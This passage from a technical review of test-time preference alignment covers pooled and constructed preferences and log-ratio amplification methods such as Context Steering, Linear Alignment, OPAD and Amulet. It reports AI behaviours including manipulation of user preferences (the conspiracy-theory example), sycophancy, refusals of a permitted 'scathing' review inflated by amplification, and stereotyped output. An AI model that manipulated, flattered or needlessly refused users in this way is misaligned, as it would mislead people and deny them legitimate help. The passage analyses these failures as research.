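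Choices also leave the scale of the reward uncertain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold b for one of them. The evidence drifts at speed v, the difference in utility between the options. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), so only the product of b and v can be inferred from choices. Someone with v = 0.5 and b = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and so does someone with v = 0.25 and b = 2, who cares half as much but decides more carefully. In this model the second person takes four times as long on average, so response times can distinguish the two. This matters for test-time methods because the right size of β depends on the scale of the reward.

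Pooling different people's choices causes more damage. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. The first four rows of this table are the rewards, and the last follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
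| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating one of the other two, picked at random | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins slightly more comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by this win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Such a reward therefore ranks the medium summary first. As in the earlier example of 60 and 40 labellers, the near-tie also doesn't show how strongly two thirds of these people feel.

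A majority's preferences can also outweigh those of a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

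Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous choices alone, though an approximate correction is possible if each choice is paired with a second one by the same person. Echenique and colleagues recover the average using response times, even if each person makes only one choice, provided that everyone has the same threshold. Standard alignment datasets don't record response times, and the time a person spends reading a long answer would have to be accounted for separately.

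Serving one user at a time removes only part of the pooling problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, and their examples include the day of the week and the person's identity. If a user likes short answers at work and long ones at home, and the user's location isn't an input, the reward model will average the two sets of preferences as it would those of two people.

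### Preferences that people make up when asked

The work discussed so far assumes that the user's reward exists, even when the data can't determine it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that often it doesn't. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In one well-known result, people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

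They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In a fifth of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those pairs, the prompt and response were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54.

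Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, where the person had real but competing considerations. The Kanye answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The ratings disagreed in all 44 cases, so these figures break down the types of inconsistency but don't measure how common it is. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange could support a preference at all.

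One reply is that a noisy preference is still a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of situations, it is reasonable to give A a somewhat higher reward. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But they still object that this reading doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

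The objection applies more to test-time methods that ask users to compare responses than to those that use unprompted instructions. A user who types "Be concise" without being asked has presumably noticed something about the answers and is unlikely to be inventing an opinion to be polite. But a user who has to choose between two similar responses ten times in a row is much like a paid annotator, and the design of the questions then affects the result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects both people's latent preferences and the interface used to collect it.

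### Preferences that change, and software that changes them

A user's genuine preferences can change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that ordinary training fixes the preference data at the time of collection, while the user and the world keep changing. Test-time methods handle this well because they can take in a new preference with every request, but they have no way to resolve conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences.

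*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. A method that serves her "current" preference orders the food. That may be right, but whoever defines the reward as the current preference has then settled a question about Alice's autonomy without discussing it.

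It is harder to say what the reward represents when the AI system itself changes the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function depend on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their example, a user named Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories yields a positive total from the third step on.

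Judging every outcome by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the same rule fails for Derek, who wants to be a poet. Under that rule the assistant should encourage him, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one. Judging by the person's final preferences instead rewards any change that makes the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages influence the person may not want or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. One cautious rule is to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI system at all.

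Amulet comes closest to what Carroll and colleagues call a myopic objective. It optimises each token separately, so it can't plan to change a user's tastes over several weeks. But Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that a short horizon doesn't rule out harmful influence. A clickbait headline gets a high reward now and reduces trust later, and a system that optimises only the present step will choose it. Methods that learn from users' choices have a different weakness. The user judges a response after reading it, so a response can win by persuading the user that it is good. Carroll and colleagues see this as one explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them.

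The best reply is that people often want to be influenced. Students use tutors and patients go to therapy in order to change. Carroll and colleagues add that people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count, and are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can do the same.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much personalisation itself changes people. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a survey. Over the five days, people changed how competent, useful and close to them they considered the AI, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. This suggests that a model can change its users without being fitted to them.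 Personalisation did affect attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. The study was short, however, and it tested personal information in the prompt, which is a gentler intervention than amplifying a stated preference at every token.

### Whether a preference is the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that people come to prefer an option only after evaluating the options by several standards and, if they can, weighing those standards against each other. A record of the preference leaves out the reasons for it, which determine what the person would want in a new situation. For example, one user writes "Be concise" because their phone screen is small, and another because they dislike padding. The first might be happy with a long answer in short paragraphs, but the second would not.

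Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind a request, and takes other people into account. They say the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, as a separate task from learning how to help. On this view, r is a reasonable target for length, tone and reading level, within limits that r doesn't set.

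The latent reward, as Zhang and colleagues define it, contains only the user's preference at the time of the request. Suppose the user with the flat battery asks for a scathing review of the garage that replaced it. A month later the user may prefer a different review, especially if the fault turns out to have been a light left on overnight. The reward excludes that later preference. It also excludes the interests of the garage's owner and its other customers, who could accept a harsh review but not a false one.

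The gap between the request and the later judgement exists partly because the user lacks information. An assistant could aim for what the user would want if better informed, and mention that batteries also go flat for other reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it doesn't help when a person's values change without any new information. The gap is also hard to measure, because most ratings come right after the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser-based system that asks people to reassess a response once they have seen its consequences. Its two-week trial had eight participants, enough to test the system but too few to estimate how often people change their minds.

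What a user wants can conflict with other people's interests, and learning more about the user won't resolve that conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most truthfully say yes, but the copyright holders have a claim that no survey of readers can settle. One remedy the paper considers is giving the holders a veto.

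The obvious formal alternative is to add the other people's rewards to the user's. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several people with different payoffs, and they point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply. People may also misrepresent what they want to influence the result. Fickinger and colleagues examine how much less tempting this is when people have to show their preferences through actions that leave them worse off if they mislead. Typing a misleading instruction has almost no such penalty, and the garage's owner isn't part of the conversation anyway.

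In practice, the interests of other people enter test-time alignment through the reference distribution, which reflects whatever the developers trained the model to refuse or avoid. Shirali and colleagues note that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The KL penalty preserves some of that shared policy, but it does not distinguish changes in style from changes in honesty. Giving more weight to an instruction to be "scathing" raises the probability of every token the instruction favours, and some of those tokens may be part of a false accusation.

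## Using a stated preference as a substitute for the reward

When a user types "Be concise", the words are evidence about the latent reward, but they don't give a number for any particular token. The most common proxy reward gets these numbers from the model's reaction to the words. The software runs the model twice on the same prompt and prefix, once with the preference prompt and once without it, and compares the two probabilities of each token a:

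d(a) = log π_pref(a) − log π_base(a)

This log-ratio signal is positive for tokens the preference prompt made more likely and negative for tokens it made less likely. In the earlier example, "Be concise" raised the probability of a full stop from 0.2 to 0.6, so the full stop has a signal of log 3, or 1.10. The probabilities of the comma and "and" halved, so both have a signal of −0.69.

### What the log-ratio measures

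Bayes' rule gives the signal a second meaning. Let p stand for the preference prompt, and suppose that the model describes a population in which some users state p and others don't. Then π_pref(a) is P(a | s₀, s, p), and π_base(a) is P(a | s₀, s), the probability of the token when we don't know whether the user stated p. By Bayes' rule,

P(p | s₀, s, a) = P(p | s₀, s) · P(a | s₀, s, p) / P(a | s₀, s)

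Taking logarithms and moving one term to the left gives

log P(p | s₀, s, a) − log P(p | s₀, s) = log π_pref(a) − log π_base(a) = d(a)

So d measures how strongly a token suggests that the user stated the preference. For example, a reader who sees the answer as it appears, but not the user's instructions, might think after "Cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery" that there is a 10% chance the user asked for brevity. The reader should raise this to 30% if the next token is a full stop and lower it to 5% if it is a comma.

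Over a whole response y, the signals of successive tokens add up to log P(p | s₀, y) − log P(p | s₀), because the reader's belief after one token is the starting belief for the next. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) uses the same log-ratio to train a model from feedback. It identifies the total as the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, a standard measure of how much knowing one changes the probability of the other.

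Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) used it to make images fit their labels more closely without a separate classifier. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied it to language models by comparing predictions with and without the prompt. The image paper warns that a classifier derived by applying Bayes' rule to an imperfect model is not guaranteed to perform well, and this applies to text too.

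A language model's probabilities don't fit this derivation exactly. If the preference prompt raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, Bayes' rule implies that at most 2% of users could have stated the preference at that point. Otherwise the reader's belief that the user stated it would rise above 100% after seeing the token. Nothing in the model enforces this limit, because the two probabilities come from separate runs. The derivation also assumes a baseline in which we don't know whether the user stated a preference, but in the run without the preference prompt, the user has visibly stated none. Strictly, then, d is the change in the log-odds between a user who stated p and one who stated nothing. It is still evidence for the preference, but on a slightly different scale.

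### Amplifying the signal

Putting d in place of the reward in the KL-penalised formula, with π_pref as the reference distribution and c = 1/β, gives a family of distributions:

π_c(a) = π_pref(a)·exp( c·d(a) ) / Z

The amplification weight c is the number of extra times the signal is added. At c = 0 the result is π_pref, which is ordinary prompting, and at c = −1 it is π_base. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the preference's effect, and values above 0 strengthen it. Each unit increase in c multiplies a token's weight by P(p | s₀, s, a), so setting c = 1 counts a single "Be concise" as two independent pieces of evidence.

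For the earlier prefix "Low temperatures", π_base gives "significantly", "can" and "reduce" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If adding "Be concise" changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the signals are log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18, log 1 = 0 and log 2 = 0.69. At c = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.5·(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.417, 0.3·1 = 0.3 and 0.2·2 = 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 1.117, gives 0.37, 0.27 and 0.36.

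| c | "significantly" | "can" | "reduce" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (π_base) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 (π_pref) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

At c = 1, "reduce" is almost level with "significantly", but greedy decoding still picks "significantly" until c reaches about 1.05. Software that uses greedy decoding can therefore show no effect at one value of c and produce a different sentence at a slightly higher one.

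Large values of c are risky because d depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, however small both are. Suppose the probability of an odd fourth token rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 when the user asks for brevity. The token's signal is log 100, or 4.6, far above that of "reduce". Its probability becomes about 8% at c = 1 and about 87% at c = 2. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold to avoid tokens that are very unlikely under ordinary prompting, even if they are strong evidence for the prompt. The threshold has no basis in Bayes' rule, but the paper reports that it works well in practice.

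### What has to be true for the signal to track the reward

The best distribution depends only on differences in reward divided by β. So d can replace the reward r without loss if, at each prefix, d(a) equals r(a) times a positive number, plus a constant, where both numbers are the same for every token.

The "In-Context Assumption" from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) would justify this substitution. Under this assumption, a model that has just seen a demonstration approximates the best next policy. If the same holds for a model given a preference prompt, then π_pref is proportional to π_base·exp(r/β₀) for some strength β₀, so d is r/β₀ minus a constant.

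If π_pref is already the best policy for this user, the software should sample from it without amplification. In that case, amplification produces π_base·exp( (1 + c)·r/β₀ ), which is the best policy for a smaller penalty, β₀/(1 + c). Amplification helps only if the preference prompt moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, OPAD, on the premise that the model has the knowledge to do what the user wants but complies only partly when told to.

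An answer can also suggest that the user stated a wish without granting it. For example, opening with "You asked me to keep this short, so" is strong evidence that the user asked for brevity, but it makes the answer eight words longer. More generally, *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* reports that in its training setting the signal rewards generic tokens about as much as tokens specific to the problem.

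### Context Steering

The simplest method in the family is Context Steering. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, compute the logits with and without a piece of context and add λ times the difference to the logits with it. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that disappears in the softmax, so λ is c. (Their paper also writes the result as π_base times the ratio π_pref/π_base to the power λ, but the update rule implies a power of 1 + λ.)

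The context can be a preference or a fact about the user. When He and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to explain Newton's second law with the context "I am a toddler", the model gave the formula and an example with two cars at λ = −1. At λ = 0 it described the law as a secret code about pushing toy cars, and at λ = 3 its answer opened with "WOWZA!" and giggling.

To test whether people notice such differences, He and colleagues paired stated genre preferences with questions about films that didn't fit them, such as "I enjoy comedy movies" with a question about *Blade Runner 2049*. They generated 70 responses to 14 pairs, one for each pair at each of five values of λ from −1 to 3. Fifteen participants rated how personalised each response was on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing λ. The rank correlation between λ and the ratings was 0.67, where 1 would mean that ratings always rose with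 λ.

This is good evidence that λ controls something people can see, but weaker evidence that it raises the user's reward. The participants rated answers for an imaginary fan of each genre and were told to ignore factual accuracy. The λ = 3 answer about *Blade Runner 2049* described humorous exchanges between the film's androids and comic relief from Jared Leto's "campy" delivery. A comedy fan who chose the film on that basis would probably be disappointed. Part of the correlation must also come from ordinary prompting, since at λ = −1 the model never received the genre.

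He and colleagues separately tested for side effects. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. When λ was above about 4 or below about −4, the model began to run words together and insert fragments of other languages, as we would expect if rare tokens with large ratios were being chosen too often.

In one test by He and colleagues, a negative λ, which reduces the influence of the context, worked best. The model had to paraphrase a tweet in a user's style, with the user's past tweets as context (24 of them in the printed example). The overlap with what the user actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.39 with ordinary prompting, 0.36 at λ = 0.2 and 0.42 at λ = −0.5. They suggest that reducing the influence of the old tweets helped because most of them were irrelevant. A short instruction such as "Be concise" contains less irrelevant material than two dozen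 tweets, which is a reason to expect amplification to work better with it.

A negative λ doesn't produce the opposite of a preference. With the context "I am weak in STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and λ = −3, the model did not write for an expert. He et al. point out that being good at art and being average at STEM are also opposites of being weak at STEM, so moving away from the statement doesn't steer the model toward any particular one.

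When a user states several preferences, He and colleagues start from the logits without any context and add each context's signal multiplied by its own weight. A weight of 1 corresponds to ordinary prompting, or c = 0. When they asked for a place to visit in Tokyo with the contexts "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous", each at a weight of 1, the answer was all about food. Equal weights don't give the contexts equal influence, because some statements change the model's predictions more than others.

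### Inferring a hidden context

Software that can compute the probability of a text at each value of λ can also find which value best explains a given text. Suppose we see the word "reduce" in the earlier example and start with equal belief in the five values of c in the table. The likelihoods are in the last column. Dividing each by their sum, 1.94, raises our belief in c = 3 from 20% to 38% and lowers our belief in c = −1 to 5%. For a longer text, we would multiply the probabilities of all its tokens before comparing the values of c.

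One can also fix λ and infer the context. He et al. tried this on tweets that express hatred indirectly. For each tweet, they chose the most likely underlying statement from two or three candidates.

| Target of the tweets | Candidates | Context Steering | Asking a language model directly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82% | 50% | 88% |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

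The method did much better than the direct question in one group, somewhat better in another and no better in the third. Guessing would be right half the time with two candidates and a third of the time with three.

This is attractive for test-time alignment because software might infer an unstated preference from a user's own messages, somewhat as the robot in an assistance game infers the human's goal from actions. He et al. did not test that use, and one of their results suggests that it could easily go wrong. They generated explanations for different kinds of reader and inferred how much of a beginner each was written for. The explanation for a toddler was rated as less suited to a beginner than the others. Its babyish style was so unlike the texts for "beginner" and "familiar" readers that comparing those two contexts was no longer meaningful.

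They also found that a single context is a poor probe, because "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes every sentence about STEM more likely, including difficult ones. They recommend taking the difference between opposite statements, such as low and high proficiency, to cancel the shared topic. The same problem can affect generation. At a positive λ, the user who was "weak in STEM" asked about Newton's second law and got a list of what the letters in the formula stand for, with advice to learn Python and calculus.

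### Linear Alignment

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, arrive at almost the same edit by a different route. They treat the model's output for the next token as a vector μ and look for the vector with the highest long-run value Q, under the constraint that it stays close to the original vector μ₀. With ordinary straight-line distance, the argument goes like this:

1. Close to μ₀, approximate Q by a linear function, Q(μ₀) + g·(μ − μ₀). Here g is the gradient, the direction in which Q rises fastest.
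2. Require the distance between μ and μ₀ to be at most η.
3. A linear function inside a ball is largest at the edge, in the direction of g. So the best vector is μ₀ + η·g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Nobody knows Q or its gradient, so use the difference between the model's outputs with and without the preference prompt as g.

The first three steps are sound as long as the move is small. The fourth is a definition that Gao and colleagues adopt, and their method relies on it just as Context Steering relies on d. They add a rule for the size of the move, but they replace the theoretical value of η with one they tune by hand.

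Whether Linear Alignment belongs to the amplification family depends on how strictly we define the family. The published algorithm takes the difference between the two sets of logits, divides it by its length N, and adds η times the result. Starting from the base logits, as in step 3, this gives

π(a) = π_base(a)·exp( (η/N)·d(a) ) / Z, so c = η/N − 1

At any one prefix, then, the result is a member of the family. But c changes from prefix to prefix because N does. If η is 4, a prefix where the preference prompt makes a difference of length 2 gets c = 1, and one where the difference has length 0.5 gets c = 7. Every edit has the same length in logits, which prevents very large changes where the preference already has a strong effect. The cost is that the method amplifies most where the preference prompt mattered least, for instance in the middle of a long word, and small differences there may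 be mostly noise. (The derivation writes g as a difference of probabilities instead of logits, which would take the result outside the family. A large enough multiple of that difference would also make some probabilities negative.)

Gao and colleagues tested Linear Alignment on 536 questions, each with four user descriptions and a matching answer for each. Given one description, the model had to pick the matching answer. Linear Alignment raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 66.1% to 77.2%, and that of Vicuna-7B from 57.1% to 67.0%. Llama-2-7B-Chat improved only from 53.8% to 57.1%. Gao and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on general helpfulness and harmlessness made it less responsive to individuals. The test shows that amplification helps a model recognise a suitable answer, which may be easier than writing one.

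GPT-4 also judged written answers for general helpfulness and harmlessness. With Qwen-72B-Chat, answers from the preference prompt alone beat the model's ordinary answers in 16% of cases and lost in 15%. Answers from Linear Alignment beat the ordinary answers in 32% of cases and lost in 14%. So the prompt alone hardly improved the answers, but it shifted the probabilities slightly in a useful direction, which is when amplifying the shift ought to work.

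### OPAD

Zhu and colleagues object that Linear Alignment's approximation holds only for small changes, so the preference prompt has to be subtle. Their method, OPAD, drops the approximation. The user or developer writes a principle, such as an instruction to answer concisely or to act as a poet, and the reward for a token is the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the principle. OPAD maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_pref. As we have seen, the solution is π_pref·exp(d/β)/Z, so OPAD belongs to the amplification family, with c = 1/β. Zhu and colleagues used β = 1 (c = 1) for general tasks and β = 2 (c = 0.5) for personalised ones.

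OPAD's justification for the reward is less convincing than the formula. The paper argues that making the distribution with the principle as different as possible from the one without it can substitute for making it close to what people prefer. This assumes that the model's usual distribution matches people's preferences poorly, that the principle matches them well, and that the usual distribution covers every token the distribution with the principle might use. But a distribution can be far from a bad one without being near a good one. In our three-token example, the distribution with the largest KL divergence from π_base puts all its probability on "reduce", because that token is the least likely under π_base. With a full vocabulary, it would put all its probability on some absurd token. OPAD avoids this only because its final objective penalises moving away from π_pref.

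The published reward also includes the log-ratio of the previous token. That token is already fixed, so its log-ratio is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Zhu and colleagues report that including it raised OPAD's win rate against ordinary prompting from 30.3% to 35.8% on Vicuna with greedy decoding. The formula can't produce that difference, so either the experiments didn't follow the formula or the judge's verdicts vary enough between runs to shift the win rate by several points.

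The most informative results compare OPAD with simply putting the principle in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that OPAD won and lost, as judged by a Llama-3-70B model. The role-play tasks ask for answers in the style of a researcher, manager, poet or talk-show host.

| Model | General dialogue: won / lost | Role-play: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 22.8 |
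| Vicuna-7B | 43.5 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 7.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8 / 25.3 | 46.5 / 15.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5 / 27.3 | 39.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5 / 16.5 | 35.0 / 15.0 |

OPAD beat prompting in every row of the results table, by a larger margin for principles that required something unusual. Its advantage over other methods was smaller. In general dialogue judged by GPT-4-Turbo, it tied with Linear Alignment on Mistral-7B at 25.3% each. On Vicuna-7B, it scored 25.3% against 36.3% for best-of-16 sampling, though that method needs a trained reward model.

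Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit less, because they already follow instructions well. Gao and colleagues conclude the opposite, because their Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion parameters gained more over prompting than those with 4 and 7 billion. Neither group tested a model released after 2024, so the question is open for models that follow a simple request almost every time.

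Zhu and colleagues also varied β on the role-play tasks:

| β | c | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

Raising c from 0.5 to 1 barely increased OPAD's wins and more than doubled its losses. At c = 2, it lost more often than it won. This looks like over-optimisation, in which pushing a proxy too far worsens the thing it stands for. Participants in the Context Steering study gave their highest average ratings at λ = 3, but they rated only personalisation. The two results are compatible if stronger amplification keeps making the preference more visible after it has stopped improving the answer.

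The methods also slow generation by different amounts. OPAD took about twice as long per token as ordinary generation. Linear Alignment ran both versions of the prompt as one batch and slowed Vicuna-7B only from 46 to 42.4 tokens per second.

### Where the signal fails

**The model doesn't know how to do what the user wants.** Amplification can only redistribute probability using associations the model already has. A user who asks for an answer in the style of a little-known local poet will get increasingly generic poetry as c rises. Of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, Pythia-2.8B comes closest to this case. On the role-play tasks, its OPAD answers won 26.3% of comparisons with its answers without any principle and lost 30.8%. Zhu and colleagues accept that such models need training.

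If the model ignores the preference prompt, π_pref equals π_base, so d is zero for every token and stays zero when multiplied by any c. If the two distributions are nearly equal, the fixed step in Linear Alignment turns the small difference into a full-sized edit.

**A preference prompt can make the model refuse.** Suppose a user asks for a "scathing" review, and that word raises the probability of the answer opening with a refusal from 1% to 30%. At c = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.3·30 = 9 for a refusal and 0.7·(0.7/0.99) ≈ 0.49 for any other opening, so the probability of a refusal rises to about 95%. The user is now much less likely to get any review. He et al. observed the same tendency when they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to link words with men's and women's names while amplifying statements such as "All genders are equal". Refusals became more common as λ rose. A refusal may have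 been the better answer in that test, but amplification would have made refusals more common even if it had been the worse one.

In a test of social bias, the amplified statement about equality made models more accurate on questions the text did not answer, because they more often declined to guess from a person's age or gender. Adding the statement made them less accurate when the text contained the answer.

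Amplifying a fact about the user can also amplify the model's stereotypes. He et al. gave the model the context "I am a black person interested in science" and again asked about Newton's second law. At λ = −1, the answer was an ordinary explanation. At λ = 3, the answer illustrated the law with a police officer running to stop the user, and calculated the officer's force. The context didn't mention police; the model associated them with the user being black. Amplifying a fact about a person is riskier than amplifying an instruction because the user hasn't said how the fact should affect the answer.

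The signal contains information only about the stated preference and whatever the model associates with it, so it can miss wishes the user never put into words. If a user hates exclamation marks but asked only for brevity, d won't reduce them unless the model happens to associate brevity with fewer exclamation marks. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead computes log-ratios for a predefined list of attributes, such as "emotional", and uses the user's past choices to weight each one. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains the contrast by switching off the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contribute most to personalisation, and amplifies the difference this makes to the logits.

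A user's stated preference may be accurate but apply to only some of their requests. *EXACT* (2026) reports that the same user's preferences can differ across prompts and topics, so its method retrieves only those that fit the current prompt. Amplifying a preference that doesn't suit the current request makes the answer less suitable for the user, even though it follows the stated preference more closely.

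## Amulet: repeated optimisation for each token

OPAD and Context Steering add the log-ratio signal to the model's predictions once per token, at a strength chosen in advance. Amulet, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the next-token distribution dozens of times before drawing each token. After each change, it recomputes the signal from the new distribution and uses it to make the next change. The procedure comes from online learning, and Zhang and colleagues believe they are the first to use it for test-time preference alignment.

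### Online learning and follow-the-regularized-leader

In online learning, the learner uses a policy π_t in each round t and then observes the utility function U_t, which measures how good each policy was in that round. It uses all the utility functions observed so far to choose π_(t+1). The usual measure of failure is regret, the total utility of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the learner's total utility.

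The simplest rule is to follow the leader, which means choosing whatever would have done best so far. This can fail badly. Suppose software chooses between a short and a long answer every day. On day 1 the short answer is worth 0.5 and the long one 0. After that, the long answer is worth 1 and the short one 0 on even days, and the values are swapped on odd days. After day 1 the short answer leads by 0.5, so the software chooses it on day 2 and earns 0. Now the long answer leads by 0.5, so the software chooses it on day 3, when the short one is better. The software chooses the worse answer every day from day 2 onwards, although always giving the short answer would have earned about 0.5 a day.

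Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) fixes this by adding a term that discourages extreme policies:

π_(t+1) = arg max_π [ Σᵢ Uᵢ(π) − φ(π)/η ], summing i from 1 to t

Here φ is the regulariser, a bowl-shaped function that is lowest at some moderate policy, and η is the learning rate. A larger η weakens the regulariser, so the policy responds more to the utilities. If φ is the negative entropy, which is lowest when all options are equally likely, each option's probability is proportional to *e* to the power of η times its total utility so far. With η = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gives the leading answer a probability of only 0.56. The software then picks the better answer 44% of the time, so its average utility is 0.44 a day instead of zero.

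### The algorithm

Amulet runs a small online-learning problem for every token. It uses the letters λ and η, which earlier methods used for other things. In Amulet, λ is the weight of a KL penalty and η is the learning rate. For one token, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and prefix twice, with and without the preference prompt. The first run gives the starting policy π₁, which is π_pref, and the second gives π_base.
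2. Give each token a utility based on the current policy: u_t(a) = α·(log π_t(a) − log π_base(a)).
3. Define the utility of a whole policy as its average token utility minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy: U_t(π) = Σₐ π(a)·u_t(a) − λ·D_KL(π ‖ π₁).
4. Choose the next policy: π_(t+1) = arg max_π [ Σᵢ Uᵢ(π) − (1/η)·D_KL(π ‖ π_t) ], summing i from 1 to t.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there is a policy π_T. Sample a token from it, add the token to the prefix and return to step 1.

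The last term in step 4 is the regulariser, which pulls the policy toward the previous policy. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of regulariser, known as a proximal term, to make the optimisation more stable. Standard FTRL would pull the policy toward equal probabilities, which makes no sense when most tokens in the vocabulary are wrong at any given point. They set α = 2, λ = 2 and η = 10, and run the loop with T = 60 in their timing tests.

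Amulet's loop gets no new information after step 1, unlike in the example of the two answers, where each day brought new information about what was better. The user wrote the preference prompt beforehand, and the model doesn't run again until the next token. The utility changes between rounds only because π_t changes. Zhang and colleagues say the purpose is to gradually amplify the difference the preference prompt makes, until the loop has fully exploited the information in the prompt.

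### Solving step 4

Searching for the best policy in every round for every token would be very slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by solving step 4 exactly, and in their conference slides they call this solution their main contribution. The derivation resembles the earlier one for a single KL penalty, but with two penalties.

1. Write the objective for a fixed round t. The utilities add up to Σₐ π(a)·Σᵢ uᵢ(a), and the t copies of the first penalty add up to tλ·D_KL(π ‖ π₁). The proximal term is (1/η)·D_KL(π ‖ π_t).
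2. Add a Lagrange multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to 1, take the derivative with respect to π(a) and set it to zero: Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − tλ·[log( π(a)/π₁(a) ) + 1] − (1/η)·[log( π(a)/π_t(a) ) + 1] − μ = 0.
3. Collect the terms with log π(a): (tλ + 1/η)·log π(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a) + tλ·log π₁(a) + (1/η)·log π_t(a) + constant.
4. Multiply by η and divide by tλη + 1.

The result is the update that Amulet uses:

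log π_(t+1)(a) = [ η·Σᵢ uᵢ(a) + tλη·log π₁(a) + log π_t(a) ] / (tλη + 1) + constant

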